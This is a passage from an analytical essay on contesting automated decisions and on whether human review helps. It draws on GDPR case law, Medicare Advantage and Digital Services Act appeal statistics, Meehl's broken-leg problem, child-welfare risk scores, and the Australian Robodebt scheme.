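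A law can grant such a right in very different forms. Kaminski and Urban sort these forms along two axes, which *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025) describes in some detail. One axis separates rules from standards. Under a contestation rule, the law fixes the details in advance, such as the notice people must receive and the deadlines for complaining and replying. Under a contestation standard, the law establishes only that people may contest a decision, and somebody else, possibly the company itself, works out how. The other axis separates laws that provide only a process from laws that also set the grounds on which a challenger is entitled to win. Together the axes give four archetypes, and the four laws that Kaminski and Urban study fit them roughly as follows.

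| | Process only | Process and grounds for winning |
|---|---|---|
| **Details fixed in advance** | US copyright law on "notice and takedown", which tells users how to object when a platform removes their upload | The US Fair Credit Billing Act, which lists the billing errors a cardholder may dispute and sets deadlines |
| **Details left open** | The GDPR's right to contest an automated decision | The EU's "right to be forgotten", under which people can have a search engine drop certain results about them |

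Article 22 of the GDPR is in the weakest position of the four. It gives people a right to contest a decision but doesn't say how they can do so or what they must show to succeed. A standard this open can cover loans, exam grades and job applications, but a company that designs the procedure for challenging its own decisions has little reason to design a good one. The lack of grounds matters less in welfare cases than in lending, because welfare law already states who qualifies for a benefit, so a claimant can prove that a refusal was wrong. A loan applicant usually has no entitlement to the loan, so a reviewer can listen to everything the applicant has to say and refuse again.

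### What a challenger needs

People cannot contest a decision they have not heard about, so they need notice at a minimum. Michigan's fraud questionnaires did not provide it because they went unread. A challenger also needs reasons for the decision, and in 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on what standard those reasons must meet.

The dispute concerned a mobile phone contract worth €10 a month. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian operator turned a customer down because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025) notes that her credit score was good. An Austrian court held that the agency had failed to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved," as the GDPR requires,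 and a second court then asked what the agency had to tell her.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the agency must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, because hardly anyone could make sense of it. The Court suggested that it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency claims that an explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs her interest in the explanation against the agency's interest in secrecy. National law may not automatically deny access whenever a trade secret is at stake. The ruling's practical test for an explanation is whether the person can use it to challenge the decision.

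An explanation still comes from the organization that made the decision, and the recipient has to take its word. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, considers a loan applicant who learns that the lender refused her for "insufficient credit history." She may understand this perfectly well and still have no means of verifying that the lender read her history correctly, or of comparing her treatment with that of similar applicants. Stewart lists five ways in which a challenge can fail:

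- The person gets no reasons.
- The person gets reasons but no evidence to test them against.
- The person has evidence but nowhere to take it.
- A forum exists, but its reviewers have no published standards and can decide as they like.
- The person wins and nothing changes, as when a credit bureau admits a mistake but leaves the record as it was.

To fix the second problem, Stewart proposes a right to put altered facts through the system and see whether the result changes. The loan applicant could enter her own details with two more years of credit history, or with a lower debt, without seeing how the program works. The Court of Justice also thought such comparisons might be useful, but its approach lets the company choose which ones to report, while Stewart's proposal leaves the choice to the applicant.

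Stewart supports the proposal with 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 19 countries. Among the disputes that had ended, challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109, while those who obtained none succeeded in one of 11. Stewart says that this large gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and which challengers get evidence, and so does not show what access would do for everyone else. The coding is also a reason for caution, because Stewart did all of it alone and, in borderline cases, counted challengers as having partial access if they could make specific, testable claims about the system. People who can do that probably have better cases to begin with.

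In six of the cases in the data, people challenging online platforms had full access to the evidence and still lost, because an American statute shields platforms from liability. Evidence doesn't help someone whose complaint the law does not recognize. A US agency won $365,000 from the tutoring company iTutorGroup, whose hiring software screened out older applicants, by comparing results across many people. No rejected applicant could have seen that pattern in a single rejection letter. An individual right to contest is poorly suited to discovering such discrimination, which is a good reason to have audits as well.

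The final requirement is a reviewer with the power to change the result and the time to consider doing so. The GDPR provides for "human intervention," but Green observed that lawmakers who mandate human review rarely define what meaningful intervention involves.

### Two systems with many appeals

Two large systems publish figures on what happens when people do object. One is Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which 33 million older and disabled Americans received their public health insurance in 2024. Almost all of these plans require prior authorization for some treatments, meaning the insurer must agree to pay before the patient receives the care. KFF, an American health policy research group, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that insurers decided 52.8 million requests that year and denied 4.1 million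 of them in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, or roughly 470,000, and insurers at least partly reversed their decision in 80.7 percent of those appeals.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025, the latest year with data, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests and reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. The fall from 81 to 67 percent may not be a real change, because the newer figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent requests. The new reporting rule also lets insurers publish percentages without the number of appeals, so readers cannot calculate how many people the 67 percent represents.

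These figures cover all denials, whether a person or software made them. Insurers increasingly use AI to process requests, and lawsuits accuse some of letting software make most of the decisions, but KFF has no breakdown separating automated denials from human ones. The figures do show that insurers' own reviewers frequently change earlier decisions when asked to, which is hard to reconcile with a general claim that reviewers rubber-stamp whatever reaches them.

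One reason may be that when a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care plans, which serve people on low incomes, and the Affordable Care Act insurance marketplaces have no such automatic step. Their insurers reversed only 47 and 43 percent of appealed denials, respectively, in 2025. The US health department's inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review encourages Medicare Advantage insurers to look more carefully the first time. If so, a reviewer's behavior depends partly on who will check it afterwards.

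The other system is online content moderation in the EU. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), people can complain to a platform that has removed their post or suspended their account. Article 20 of the act, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reprints, requires the platform to reverse an unjustified decision promptly and to give its reasons. The platform must decide complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and "not solely on the basis of automated means."

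The European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026) reports 165 million appealed decisions since the act began to apply, of which platforms reversed 30 percent. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard adds up the platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and finds that platforms reversed 17.7 million of 45.3 million decided complaints, or 39 percent. Those figures exclude another 17.8 million complaints to Google Search, which disclosed no outcomes.

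The platforms make far more decisions than users dispute. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026), in *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms Under the Digital Services Act*, counted 630 million moderation decisions that the eight largest social media platforms filed in an official database in the same six months. Even if all 45 million decided complaints had concerned those eight platforms, there would have been only about 7 complaints for every 100 decisions, and many of the complaints were about online shops. Neither total is very exact. Trujillo and colleagues found faults in every platform's data, including long periods when some platforms filed nothing.

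It is also unclear how many of these complaints a person read. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024) argues that the wording about supervision can be read as allowing staff to oversee the complaints process in general without examining each complaint. Giving each of the 45 million complaints two minutes of a person's attention would take about 1.5 million hours, or some 1,450 people working 40-hour weeks for half a year. That would be a modest expense for companies of this size, although two minutes is not much longer than the clerk with three hundred files had.

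### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Reviewers reversed about 380,000 Medicare Advantage denials in 2024, which was 81 percent of those appealed but only about 9 percent of all denials. More than 3.6 million denials went unchallenged. If every reversal corrected a mistake and every unchallenged denial was right, then 9 percent of denials were wrong. If the unchallenged denials were wrong as often as the appealed ones, the rate was 81 percent. The appeal figures alone cannot show where in that range the true rate falls, or even that it falls within the range, since reviewers make mistakes too.

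The people who appeal are unlikely to be typical. Figures from traditional Medicare, the government-run alternative to the private plans, are limited evidence of this. In 2022, according to KFF, people appealed only 1.5 percent of denials for certain medical equipment, and almost two thirds of those appeals succeeded. They appealed nearly 20 percent of denials for non-emergency ambulance transport, and about a quarter succeeded. Perhaps only people with very strong cases appealed about equipment. But a lower appeal rate did not always go with a higher success rate. For hospital services, people appealed 6.6 percent of denials, and 22 percent of those appeals succeeded.

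A reversed decision may still have been correct on the information available at the time. KFF cautions that the first request may have lacked a document that the doctor later sent. In that case, an auditor checking the insurer's program would find nothing wrong with it. For the argument from contest, this favors review, because the appeal supplied the missing fact and the patient got the treatment. But it also means that the reversal rate partly measures how badly the insurer collects information.

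Finally, the reversal rate depends on how willing an organization is to change its decisions. Centene reversed more than 90 percent of appealed Medicare Advantage denials in 2025 and Kaiser Permanente 40 percent. Among online services, Maynard reports rates from 9.6 percent at YouTube to 93.5 percent at the clothing retailer SHEIN, but these companies define complaints differently. YouTube also accounted for about 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that platforms imposed on users for "manifestly unfounded complaints." Its low reversal rate may mean that it receives many complaints with no chance of success, or that it treats the people who complain unusually harshly.

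The results of outside review are also hard to interpret. In the cases they closed in the first half of 2025, independent dispute bodies overturned 52 percent of the decisions by Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, according to the European Commission. Maynard finds that across all very large platforms in the following six months, 85.5 percent of decided disputes went against the platform. But there were only 7,770 of those, and people who pursue a complaint to a second body may have especially good cases.

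### The burden on the person harmed

Green objects that reconsideration on request comes after the harm and puts the burden of asking on the person harmed. The appeal figures support him. Almost nine in ten Medicare Advantage denials go unchallenged, although a challenge usually succeeds. On the insurance marketplaces, where the dispute is often over a bill for care the patient has already had, people appealed fewer than 1 percent of denied claims in 2024, and insurers upheld two thirds of the appealed denials, according to KFF's *Claims Denials and Appeals in ACA Marketplace Plans in 2024*. A successful appeal can also come too late for a patient who needs rehabilitation after a stroke, because a reversal can't restore what the patient loses during a two-week appeal.

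Lawmakers can shift some of this burden by delaying the effect of a decision until the time for objecting has passed, or by making the next stage automatic, as Medicare Advantage does. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* argues that the organization should have to prove its decision fair, instead of the person contesting it having to prove it unfair. None of this helps someone who never makes the first objection. Patients have doctors who know the system and can appeal for them, but an unemployed person who gets a letter from the benefits office often has nobody to do this.

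A related worry is that human attention goes mainly to people who are already well placed. In *Analog Privilege*, Lévesque (2024) uses the title phrase to mean "the unearned ability to bypass AI" and receive personal treatment from a human instead. In one of her examples, predictive child welfare systems can flag poor families who use publicly funded mental health services, while families who pay a private therapist for the same condition do not appear in the data. In another, governments and prominent users on social media escape the crude automated moderation that everyone else gets.

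This supports the defenders up to a point. The privileged families and prominent users in Lévesque's examples already get a human without a review mandate. A legal right to a reviewer offers everyone else a later and lesser version of the same thing. But even when everyone has the right, those who use it can still be mostly people with time, education and a lawyer in the family. Neither the Medicare Advantage data nor the platforms' reports include the appellants' incomes, so they cannot show how unequal the use of these rights is.

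### When appeals add errors

Huq thinks the inequality can make decisions less accurate as well as less fair. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he discusses the exam grades that the International Baccalaureate partly estimated from data in 2020, when the pandemic stopped its tests. Such a system might favor students at wealthy schools, whose families are also better able to appeal. Some would appeal low grades that were correct, and a fallible human reviewer would raise a few of them. Students whose grades the machine wrongly lowered may not appeal, and nobody would appeal a grade that was too high. Appeals could therefore leave more errors than before and favor rich students even more.

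To see when this happens, suppose a machine issues 1,000 refusals, 100 of them wrong, and people appeal 200 of the 1,000. Of the refusals appealed, the reviewer reverses 80 percent of the wrong ones and 5 percent of the right ones.

| Wrong refusals among the 200 appeals | Wrong refusals corrected | Right refusals reversed | Errors remaining | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 48 | 7 | 59 | 27.5% |
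| 20 | 16 | 9 | 93 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 4 | about 10 | about 106 | about 7% |

The middle row is what would happen if people appealed at random, since one refusal in ten is wrong and so is one appeal in ten. Even then review removes a few errors. The number rises only if fewer than about 12 of the 200 appeals concern wrong refusals, so people with good cases would have to appeal a good deal less often than people with bad ones. In the bottom row, 5 percent of the wrongly refused appeal, compared with almost 22 percent of the rightly refused. That could happen where the machine's mistakes fall mainly on people who cannot easily complain, as in Huq's example. It seems less likely where people generally know their own circumstances and can see that a refusal rests on a false fact. (The machine is equally bad in all three rows, and yet the reversal rate ranges from 7 to 27.5 percent.)

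A less careful reviewer makes Huq's outcome easier to reach. If the reviewer reversed 10 percent of the correct refusals instead of 5 percent, random appeals would leave 102 errors. Huq expects human review to go badly in this way, and cites research since the 1950s in which people who adjusted a statistical prediction mostly made it worse. How far that research applies to appeals depends on whether the reviewer gets information the machine did not have. The findings probably hold when a parent says only that a child deserved better, but they may not when a claimant provides a payslip that was missing from the machine's data.

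The totals also don't show which kinds of error remain. In the bottom row, wrongful refusals fall from 100 to 96, and about ten people receive something they were not entitled to. Appeals against refusals cannot create new wrongful refusals, so a legislature might reasonably accept this tradeoff for disability benefits. It is harder to accept when the number of places is fixed, such as at a university, because a student whose grade is raised by mistake may take a place from someone who never appealed.

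Huq would enforce his proposed right to a well-calibrated machine through compulsory audits or an ombudsman rather than appeals over individual results. He is right that individual complaints give a distorted picture of a machine's performance, but auditors can still use them to decide where to look. Once a reviewer finds that the program has counted a lodger's wages as household income, the agency can search its files for other refusals with the same mistake and correct them, even those nobody contested. To do this, it has to record why each appeal succeeded. American insurers do not have to publish the reasons for their reversals, or even which services they concerned, according to KFF's analysis of the 2025 figures.

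## The argument from cases the model did not anticipate

A reviewer can sometimes learn that a program has missed something without waiting for an appeal. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example in a 1954 book that compared clinicians' predictions with those of formulas. A formula predicts that a man will go to the cinema tonight, and such predictions are usually right. But an observer knows that the man has just broken his leg. It is sensible to predict that he will stay at home, even if the formula is more accurate than the observer on all other nights.

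Defenders of human review can therefore concede most of premise 1, the claim that reviewers cannot reliably tell a machine's wrong outputs from its right ones. They need only argue that reviewers do better in rare cases like this one, and that the law should leave someone free to act in those cases. Meehl supports them only in part, because he thought that people should usually not override the formula.

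### What a model can miss

In the broken-leg case, the model is never given a relevant fact. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a computer science department that admits graduate students based only on their undergraduate subject and grades. The department may reject a strong applicant who studied something else and then gained relevant work experience, because its data do not include that experience.

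A model can also have all the relevant facts about a person and still fail because similar cases were rare or absent in its training data. A medical condition that appears once in a dataset will hardly influence a model built to be right on average. Cen and Raghavan would not expect a model trained on American criminal cases to work well in Britain. They add that some models are too simple to capture the patterns in their own data, but that problem calls for a better model rather than a human reviewer.

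Finally, a model may predict its target correctly even though the target leaves out something that matters. *Proceed with Caution* (Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach 2021) describes an imaginary mortgage lender whose program predicts very accurately who will default. One applicant is a single mother with gaps in her employment because she could not find affordable childcare. A couple live in a district that racist lending policies once deprived of investment. Another applicant is just as likely to default but has faced no such disadvantage. The program treats them all alike. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach think this is unjust because how people came to be a credit risk affects whether their cases are really similar. They argue that only human deliberation can settle which cases are similar.

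The mortgage example is a weak argument for reviewing individual files, though. Applicants like the single mother are not rare, and a lender that wanted to treat them differently could change its criteria for everybody. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach themselves say it may often be better to change laws and institutions. An individual reviewer has more to add where nobody could have written the rule in advance. Suppose a claimant loses her benefit for missing an appointment that fell on the day of her son's funeral. People who miss appointments may tend to miss more of them, as the program predicts, but that is hardly a reason to stop her money.

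### One officer and one false alarm

The best-known case of a person overruling a machine in a situation its designers had not foreseen occurred on September 26, 1983, when the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, followed by four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, suspected a false alarm and waited for corroborating evidence instead of immediately passing the warning up the chain of command, but none came. Sunlight on high clouds, seen from the satellites' particular orbits, had set off the alarm.

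Petrov's decision shows that a person can catch an error of this kind, and that a single catch may be worth a great deal. It doesn't show how often people catch such errors, or how often they dismiss correct warnings. We also remember Petrov because he was right. His situation was unusual too, because nuclear attacks are so rare that almost any alarm announcing one is likely to be false. An official who doubts a benefits program usually faces the opposite odds, since most of its outputs are correct.

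### Individual justice

Binns (2022) argues in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops* that only human judgment can meaningfully serve what he calls individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it to earlier cases or generalizing from them. German lawyers call this *Einzelfallgerechtigkeit*, or justice in the particular case.

An earlier paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2020), gives the reasoning about machines in more detail. A model represents a person as a set of features, such as age, income and past claims. It gives everyone with the same features the same output, based on what happened to earlier people who had them. Adding features makes the groups smaller, but each person's output still depends on the records of others. A human reviewer can look at information the model does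 not use and consider mitigating circumstances that call for a different kind of reasoning.

This dispute predates machine learning. In the 1940s the psychologist Gordon Allport objected that even if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from such a home does not necessarily have an 80 percent chance of doing so. Meehl thought that if we could learn nothing about individuals from the classes they belong to, nobody could predict anything. His own example supports him, because the observer is also generalizing, from what everyone knows about people with broken legs. A reviewer who departs from a model is therefore still generalizing, but is free to use a fact that nobody listed beforehand, and this freedom is the more defensible part of Binns's argument.

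Cen and Raghavan propose a "right to be an exception" to protect unusual people. They point out that a model's accuracy is an average, which does not guarantee that the model suits any particular person. A decision-maker should therefore take enough care to rule out that a person is an exception before seriously harming them on the basis of the model's prediction. More serious harm requires more care, and how much is enough also depends on how much relevant information about the person the model uses and how uncertain its prediction remains.

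Cen and Raghavan take their legal precedent from the death penalty. In *Woodson v. North Carolina* (1976), the US Supreme Court rejected mandatory death sentences and required courts to consider the offender's character and the circumstances of the crime. Cen and Raghavan would apply similar thinking to predictions. Nobody would lock up a newborn for life because a model predicted that the child would commit murder, even if the model used everything anyone could know at birth.

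The right does not depend on proving that the model made a mistake, which helps a defendant who has been denied bail and can never prove that they would have come back for trial. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate the right even when the sentence happened to be correct, and a careful decision can turn out wrong without violating it.

But the right does not necessarily require a human. Cen and Raghavan allow the final decision-maker to be a machine if its operators can show that it properly accounts for uncertainty. A program that never imposed harm when its confidence was low might comply without any reviewer. Their advice to choose the less harmful option under uncertainty is also hard to follow in child protection, where both a needless investigation and a missed case of abuse do harm.

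### How caseworkers explain their departures

Officials seldom record why they disagree with a machine. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, 2026) uses transcripts of 41 meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, where teams of caseworkers decided whether to investigate 207 reports of suspected abuse or neglect. In a randomized trial, some teams could consult a score from 1 to 20, computed by a statistical model that used 460 items in administrative records to predict whether the authorities would remove the child from home within two years. The model did not use the new report under discussion. The teams were supposed to read that report and form a view before looking at the score.

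A score that agreed with the team's view usually ended the discussion, and Eiermann and colleagues never saw a team question one. Caseworkers found scores in the middle of the range useless. When a score contradicted them, they looked for reasons why it might be wrong, which Eiermann and colleagues sort into three groups:

- **Too much history.** One team closed a case despite a score of 19 because the concerns behind it were old and the agency had already investigated them. In another case, a caseworker thought the score was low because the only thing on record was a drunk-driving charge, whereas the real worry was what had happened since a recent divorce.
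- **Too much weight on particular risks.** Caseworkers suspected that any mention of alcohol raised the score. They themselves distinguished between a parent who drank and one who drove the child while drunk.
- **Missing context.** Some families were already working with a social worker. In one case, the team thought that the score reflected old allegations against a biological parent, although the child was staying overnight with a new stepparent.

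Many of these were broken legs in Meehl's sense (facts that the team had and the model did not), but others were guesses. The caseworkers had three hours of training, but some admitted they had not read the materials, and several wrongly assumed that the score included parents' criminal records. They also looked for faults only in scores they disagreed with, which people would do whether or not the faults were real.

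A high score changed only two decisions. In one, the team had meant to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information, but after seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to take the uncertainty seriously. Eiermann and colleagues found no significant association between the scores and the teams' decisions.

Teams that departed from the scores were not necessarily overriding correct outputs. Even at the top score of 20, the predicted chance of removal was only 35 percent. A team could accept that forecast and still reasonably conclude that this week's report gave no grounds for an investigation, because the model predicted removal, not whether the current report warranted investigation. The study covers one county soon after it introduced the tool, and the caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them. It also did not test whether their departures from the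 scores were right.

Some evidence suggests that reviewers can be free to ignore a score and still get good results. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a field experiment in which child welfare workers who had this freedom reduced children's later hospitalizations for conditions commonly associated with maltreatment, compared with workers who had no risk score. The experiment shows that the score helped the workers, but it did not test whether they made better decisions than the score would have alone.

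### Too many broken legs

Meehl's reply to the defenders is that people see too many "broken legs," meaning exceptions that the formula did not anticipate. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* quotes a 1996 preface in which Meehl referred to 136 studies comparing clinical judgment with mechanical prediction, no more than 5 percent of which favored the clinicians. Most of this research concerns people competing with a formula, while a reviewer can see the formula's answer and correct it. But Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust concluded in 1989 that clinicians free to override statistical predictions also found too many exceptions, and made more predictions worse than better.

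The original example is persuasive partly because the observer can be certain that the leg is broken, and a man with a newly broken leg almost never goes out to see a film. A judge's impression that a defendant has begun to reform is much less certain, and so is the effect of such a change on the defendant's future, but the impression may feel just as decisive to the judge.

Even a good reviewer has little room for such impressions. Suppose that a model errs only on exceptions, a share *e* of all cases, and that both kinds of error cost the same. The break-even condition for review is then the familiar one, with *h* for the catch rate and *f* for the false override rate:

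*e·h* > (1 − *e*)·*f*

If 2 percent of cases are exceptions and the reviewer catches 60 percent of them, review reduces errors only if *f*, the rate of needless overrides in ordinary cases, stays below 0.012 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.2 percent. In 1,000 cases, the reviewer corrects 12 of the 20 exceptions, so 12 needless overrides among the 980 ordinary cases would cancel the gain. A reviewer who imagines a broken leg in one of every 20 ordinary cases would make 49 needless overrides, raising the number of errors from 20 to 57.

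Only 12 of this reviewer's 61 overrides, about one in five, concerned a real exception, but the reviewer might still feel successful because they spotted most of the exceptions. Meehl and a colleague, Rosen, warned about this kind of confusion in 1955. According to *Equating Inverse Probabilities in Implicit Personality Judgments*, they noticed that psychologists confused the chance that a patient with a disorder shows a certain sign with the chance that a patient with the sign has the disorder. The second chance can be far lower when the disorder is rare.

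The result changes considerably if the two kinds of error do unequal harm. If leaving an exception uncorrected does *k* times as much harm as a needless override, the condition becomes *k·e·h* > (1 − *e*)·*f*. The table keeps exceptions at 2 percent and the catch rate at 60 percent.

| Harm of a missed exception compared with a needless override (*k*) | *f* must stay below | Share of overrides that must be right |
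|---|---|---|
| One fifth as bad | 0.24% | More than 5 in 6 |
| Equally bad | 1.2% | More than 1 in 2 |
| 5 times as bad | 6.1% | More than 1 in 6 |
| 20 times as bad | 24% | More than 1 in 21 |

Suppose a program wrongly refuses some disability benefits, and a wrongful refusal does five times the harm of a wrongful payment. A reviewer who can only turn refusals into payments is then worth having even with a false override rate of 5 percent. In child protection, by contrast, a reviewer who closes the case of a child the program correctly flagged as in danger may do far more harm than one who lets a needless investigation go ahead.

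A defender could justify almost any reviewer by choosing a large enough value for *k*. An agency should therefore decide how bad each kind of error is before it sees how its reviewers perform.

### Inconsistency and bias

Discretion lets decisions vary with the reviewer as well as with the case. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cheng and Chouldechova, 2022) found that senior workers at a child abuse hotline were far more likely than others to refer reports for investigation, after accounting for the algorithm's score. Less experienced workers stayed closer to the scores. A family's chance of being investigated may therefore depend partly on who handles the call. The senior workers may have recognized dangers that their colleagues missed, or they may only have been more cautious.

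Reviewers may also find mitigating circumstances more readily for people they sympathize with. Cheng and Chouldechova found no evidence that the link between experience and decisions differed by the child's race, but that comparison would not detect a prejudice shared by junior and senior workers. Binns recognizes that individual justice can conflict with consistency, and that uneven use of human judgment can be unfair. One applicant may get a careful hearing while another with an equally unusual case gets only the automated decision.

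Some human decisions may be less individual than this argument assumes. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) reports that simple decision trees using a few cues can accurately model judges' bail decisions. If so, many defendants already face something close to a rule. Judges could still notice the occasional exceptional fact that a rule would overlook, since a model can fit most decisions well and miss the rare ones that matter here. The paper accepts that we may want people to be able to override an algorithm when the data contain errors or a case is unusual.

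Cen and Raghavan point out that consistency can harm people whose cases are unusual. If many employers use the same hiring program, all of them may reject an applicant whom it underrates. People who judge applications make mistakes too, but different ones, so another employer may offer the applicant a job. Someone claiming unemployment benefit, however, can apply to only one agency, so they gain from this variety only if a second reviewer can look at the claim.

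### Models that read the whole file

An agency can change the program once it discovers an exception. Once a benefits program asks whether anyone in the household is a lodger, a reviewer no longer has to notice that the lodger's wages are not household income. *Perfect Lawmaking and Perfect Legal Compliance* examines the most ambitious version of this approach, the hope that AI could perfect legal rules until they gave a single correct answer in every case.

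Cen and Raghavan give two reasons to doubt that better data can remove every exception. First, more detail can leave a model with fewer comparable cases to learn from. Many earlier patients may share a person's age, height and weight, but very few will have matched that person's height and weight in every year of their lives. Second, some things are unknowable when the decision is made. A student's results at university will depend partly on friends the student has not met yet. But an admissions officer cannot foresee those friends either, so this uncertainty is a reason for anyone to be careful about imposing harm, not a reason to prefer a human.

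They also wrote in 2022 that most, if not all, models have fixed inputs, whereas a judge can consider unexpected information. Large language models have since removed much of this difference. They can read a doctor's letter even if no form has a space for it, and can work out what a broken leg means for a trip to the cinema without a special rule.

Case files contain plenty for such models to use. According to *How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker*, child welfare workers write detailed notes that give more context about a family than their numerical risk assessments do. Much of the evidence the Douglas County teams cited against the score, including a child's injury and the stepparent, came from the written reports. A model given those reports could have used the same facts. Eiermann and colleagues leave the question of how caseworkers would respond to such a tool to future research.

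Binns's argument is somewhat weaker here too. When the input is an entire case file, hardly any two people have the same features, so the model need not treat different people as identical. He could reply that the model's answer still depends on patterns in what other people wrote and did, but an experienced official's judgment also rests largely on earlier cases.

If reading the whole file reduced the exceptions from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, a reviewer with the same 60 percent catch rate would have to keep needless overrides below about 0.3 percent. The catch rate would probably fall too, because the model would already have handled the most obvious exceptions. An agency might do better to send only the strangest cases to a person, if it can recognize them.

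A reviewer who visits the home or telephones the claimant may learn something that nobody wrote down, such as that the person who reported the neglect is fighting the mother for custody, while a reviewer who only reads the same file as the model has no additional facts. An agency could let a program ask questions too, so human reviewers have the greatest advantage where someone has to be physically present or where people will confide only in another person. The case for an individual reviewer therefore depends increasingly on whether the job includes gathering information that is not in the file.

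The funeral case is different, because a language model could read about the funeral and recommend that the claimant keep her benefit, perhaps more reliably than a tired official would. But if the law gives an official discretion to excuse a missed appointment, someone still has to decide whether a program may exercise that discretion. The decision depends on who should hold that power as well as on who would use it more accurately.

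## The argument that repealing the duty removes the human and puts nothing in its place

Employing an official who can excuse a missed appointment costs money. If no law requires a person to take part in the decision, an agency may stop paying for the official without ever debating whether a program should hold that power. This worry supports a more modest defense of review mandates than the arguments from dignity or discretion. Its supporters can admit that most reviewers do a poor job, because they compare poor review with what would probably happen if the mandate were repealed.

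Defenders who make this argument dispute premise 5 of the false-assurance critique, that lawmakers can protect people better by other means. Repealing the duty of human review does not create Green's alternative, institutional oversight before an agency adopts an algorithm, even though that oversight may well be better than review by a tired clerk. Repeal takes one vote and saves money immediately, while a testing regime needs a law, a budget and people who know how to test. An agency that automated to cut costs has little reason to set one up voluntarily.

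European civil-society groups have made versions of this argument against changes to Article 22 of the GDPR. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), from the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objects that the European Commission wants to abandon a general ban on fully automated decisions. EDRi's *Beyond Simplification*, which makes the argument more fully, treats Article 22 as a limit on how far organizations may automate decisions about jobs, credit and welfare. It warns that automation could become the default if that limit weakens.

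EDRi accepts that human intervention often comes late, from someone with little time, information or authority to change the result. Green concludes from much the same facts that lawmakers should not rely on reviewers, while EDRi concludes that lawmakers should be slow to let a machine decide alone in the first place.

How bad review has to be before repeal is worth the risk depends on the chance that something better follows. Let *a* be the share of wrong decisions when the machine works alone, *r* the share with weak review, and *g* the share under a good replacement, such as thorough testing before launch. If the replacement follows repeal with probability *p*, repeal reduces the expected number of errors only if

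*p* > (*a* − *r*) / (*a* − *g*)

Suppose the machine alone gets 10 cases in 100 wrong, weak review brings this down to 9, and good testing would bring it down to 6. Repeal is then a reasonable gamble if the replacement has more than a one in four chance. If review brings the errors down to 7, the chance must exceed three in four. And if reviewers correct nothing, any chance at all is enough, so this defense can't do entirely without the claim that reviewers catch some errors. (Where reviewers add errors, repeal helps even if nothing replaces them.)

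A legislature could require both review and testing, but the formula treats them as alternatives. A critic who wants to repeal the review mandate, not just add a safeguard, therefore has to show that the mandate makes lawmakers less likely to demand testing. Green's evidence for this is mainly cases in which officials, vendors and judges pointed to human discretion to justify a doubtful tool. These cases suggest such an effect, but they don't show that the same people would have demanded tests if no human had been involved.

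### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency, Centrelink, pays unemployment benefit every fortnight, and the amount depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. The tax office holds records of what employers paid people over a year. Centrelink had long compared the two to find recipients who had underreported their earnings, but it treated a mismatch only as a reason for an employee to investigate. Staff investigated about 20,000 cases a year. They contacted the recipient and could ask the employer for payroll records, which showed what the person had earned and when.

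From 2016 an online system, soon known as Robodebt, did most of this work. It sent recipients a letter about the mismatch and left them to explain it, sometimes with payslips several years old. If they did not reply, or could not find the payslips, the system spread the tax office's figure evenly over the fortnights and calculated a debt.

Averaging gives the wrong answer for anyone whose income varies. Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in 13 fortnights of full-time work, loses the job, and correctly reports no income for the other 13 fortnights. Averaged over the year, this is A$1,000 a fortnight. The person then appears to have hidden A$13,000 of income while on benefits, and receives a demand for money they do not owe.

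The automation removed the employee who judged whether a mismatch meant anything and moved the work of finding evidence from the agency to the recipient. The number of reviews also rose sharply, and Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2017 that the department expected to start about 783,000 in a single year. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that a debt based on averaging had no legal basis. A judge who approved a class action settlement in 2021 said the government had unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion in debts from about 433,000 people.

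A Royal Commission reported on the scheme in July 2023 and called it "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal." It found that government lawyers had warned in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging in this way did not fit the law. It also found that removing the human element was a key factor in the harm. Its recommendations included a clear way for people to seek review of automated decisions, publication of the rules the programs apply, and a body with the power to monitor and audit them. The commission evidently thought a government could have both individual review and institutional oversight.

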